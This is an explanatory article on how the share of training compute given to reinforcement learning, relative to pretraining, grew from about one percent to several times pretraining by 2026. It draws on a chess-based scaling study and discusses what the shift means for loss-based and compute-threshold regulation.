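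| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (late 2025) | 1.1 million, with mid-training | 0.10 million | 9% |
| Beam (October 2026) | 3.2 million | 7.1 million | 220% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | 0.44 million | About 400% |

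DeepSeek put the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at more than 10 percent of the pretraining budget. That places it between the 2025 and 2026 models.

The figure of 400 percent for Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, is the least certain. The company reported that pretraining took less than three days but not how many chips it used, and Lambert assumed about 1,500. Reinforcement learning used 2,048 chips for nine days. Pretraining would have needed more than 6,000 chips to use as many GPU-hours, so it is more certain that reinforcement learning used more than that it used four times as many.

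Inkling's high ratio also comes largely from its short pretraining. Its reinforcement learning used only about three times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-R1's, while its pretraining used about a twenty-fifth as many as DeepSeek-V3's. The chips differed, so these comparisons are loose, but they show that a ratio of 4 doesn't always mean an enormous reinforcement learning run.

Only outside estimates of total compute are available for OpenAI and Anthropic. In the SemiAnalysis chart, pretraining falls from 67 percent of the two companies' combined compute in early 2024 to 7 percent by the end of 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5 to 55 percent. The ratio of post-training to pretraining rises from 0.075 to about 8, roughly a hundredfold. The later quarters are projections. Also, a company can run reinforcement learning many times on one base model, so a company-wide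 ratio of 8 doesn't mean that any released model had a ratio that high.

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) explains that reinforcement learning could use so much compute because tasks have become much longer. In a sample of a million rollouts from one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 2 minutes and one turn for simple instructions. Lambert thinks tasks lasting an hour or more probably use millions of tokens each. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had been a million tokens long, generating and training on them would have taken nearly half as much compute as pretraining V3.

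Developers also use compute to run language models that grade work a program can't check and monitor for misbehaviour during training. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that such monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute used to generate the output it monitored. The compute figures for InstructGPT included nothing comparable, and developers may disagree on whether to count monitoring as post-training compute.

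### Splitting a fixed budget

It is hard to test how much compute should go to reinforcement learning in large models, because each combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning needs its own expensive run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, instead used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to about 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. Each move took four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as check. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to reason before moving by writing out a tree of possible continuations, with no English, and choosing the best line. They built the trees for this training from continuations sampled from a pretrained model.

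Reinforcement learning used GRPO to train the models on chess puzzles. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and tested the resulting models on separate puzzles.

Within the range of these runs, the score R on the first attempt grew in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, C:

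R(C) = R₀ + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

Here C₀ is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that amount, and B is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, predicted R₀ well. B rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining therefore gave a model both a higher score at C₀ and a larger gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

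In an invented example, one model starts at 30 points and gains 10 from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while a model with longer pretraining starts at 40 and gains 13. After a hundredfold increase they score 50 and 66, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 16. The researchers could combine their law with an existing formula for pretraining loss to predict the score of a recipe they had not tried.

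But longer pretraining leaves less of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning. At small budgets, using almost all the compute for pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for reinforcement learning rose. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5 to 32 percent of the total budget, which is equivalent to a rise from 5 to 47 percent of pretraining compute.

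A simple rule, which is not from the study, helps explain this. Suppose that near the best split a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth A points, including its effect on the slope, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth B. If both gains are logarithmic, the score is highest when

r = B / A,

where r is the post-training ratio. If tenfold more pretraining adds 20 points and tenfold more reinforcement learning adds 10, the best ratio is 50 percent. As B rises and A falls, the best ratio goes up.

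The study is a limited guide to language models. Its largest pretraining runs for these comparisons used about 50,000 times less compute than Beam's. Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, so the researchers treat their law as describing only the early part of a curve that eventually flattens. They found the same pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The longer the model was pretrained, the faster it improved during reinforcement learning and the better it did afterward. That test used a single model size, so it supports the link between pretraining and later gains more than any particular split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

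### Was one percent a mistake in 2022?

By the rule above, a ratio of one percent is best only if tenfold more post-training helps a hundredth as much as tenfold more pretraining, which is a very low return. At that ratio, doubling post-training takes the same compute as adding one percent to pretraining, so even a modest gain would justify it.

In 2022, longer preference-based training improved models little, and over-optimisation could make them worse, so OpenAI had little reason to train InstructGPT's largest model for ten times as long. The chess study used exact rewards, so its results don't contradict this.

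Developers could already check mathematics and code automatically, however. Whether they missed an opportunity depends on how strong their base models were, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. In the chess study, weak models gained more from extra pretraining. GPT-3 was probably too weak at mathematics for long runs to be worthwhile. R1-Zero, by contrast, started from a model that already solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems.

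GPT-4 is harder to judge than V3. Its pretraining took several times as much compute and had finished by August 2022. OpenAI might have got a better model by training it on checkable problems with another 9 percent of its pretraining compute. But it would have needed suitable problems, a method that stayed stable over long answers, and some reason to expect a large gain, which nobody outside the company had published. Using one percent for post-training was sensible given the rewards available at the time, though OpenAI may have been mistaken in not looking for better rewards sooner.

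### What relied on a small ratio

When post-training took about one percent of pretraining compute, researchers compared models by pretraining compute or loss and assumed that the rest of training would make little difference. Some policy proposals for limiting AI development use the same measures.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied in December with examples of models that had nearly equal loss but very different capability scores.

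The AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose fivefold during reinforcement learning, but its pretraining loss stayed the same because pretraining was already over. Measuring the loss again afterwards wouldn't capture the improvement, since reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict ordinary text.

In the chess study, loss still predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so a developer whose model had a lower loss could expect better performance from the same additional compute. A limit on loss could therefore restrict how good a model developers have before reinforcement learning begins. To judge how capable the finished model is, a regulator would also need to know how much reinforcement learning followed, or test the model directly.

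Laws that use compute thresholds mostly avoid this problem, at least in their wording, because they count post-training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its recitals include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

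These clauses hardly mattered when post-training added one percent to pretraining compute, but now the method of counting can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Beam's pretraining used about a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate above for reinforcement learning brings the total to roughly half. Converting the reinforcement learning GPU-hours into FLOP at the utilisation achieved in pretraining would instead put the total just above the threshold.

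The ratio also matters to companies that build on other companies' models. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training on InstructGPT's scale would have been far below that threshold, but a run like Beam's on another company's base model could exceed it.
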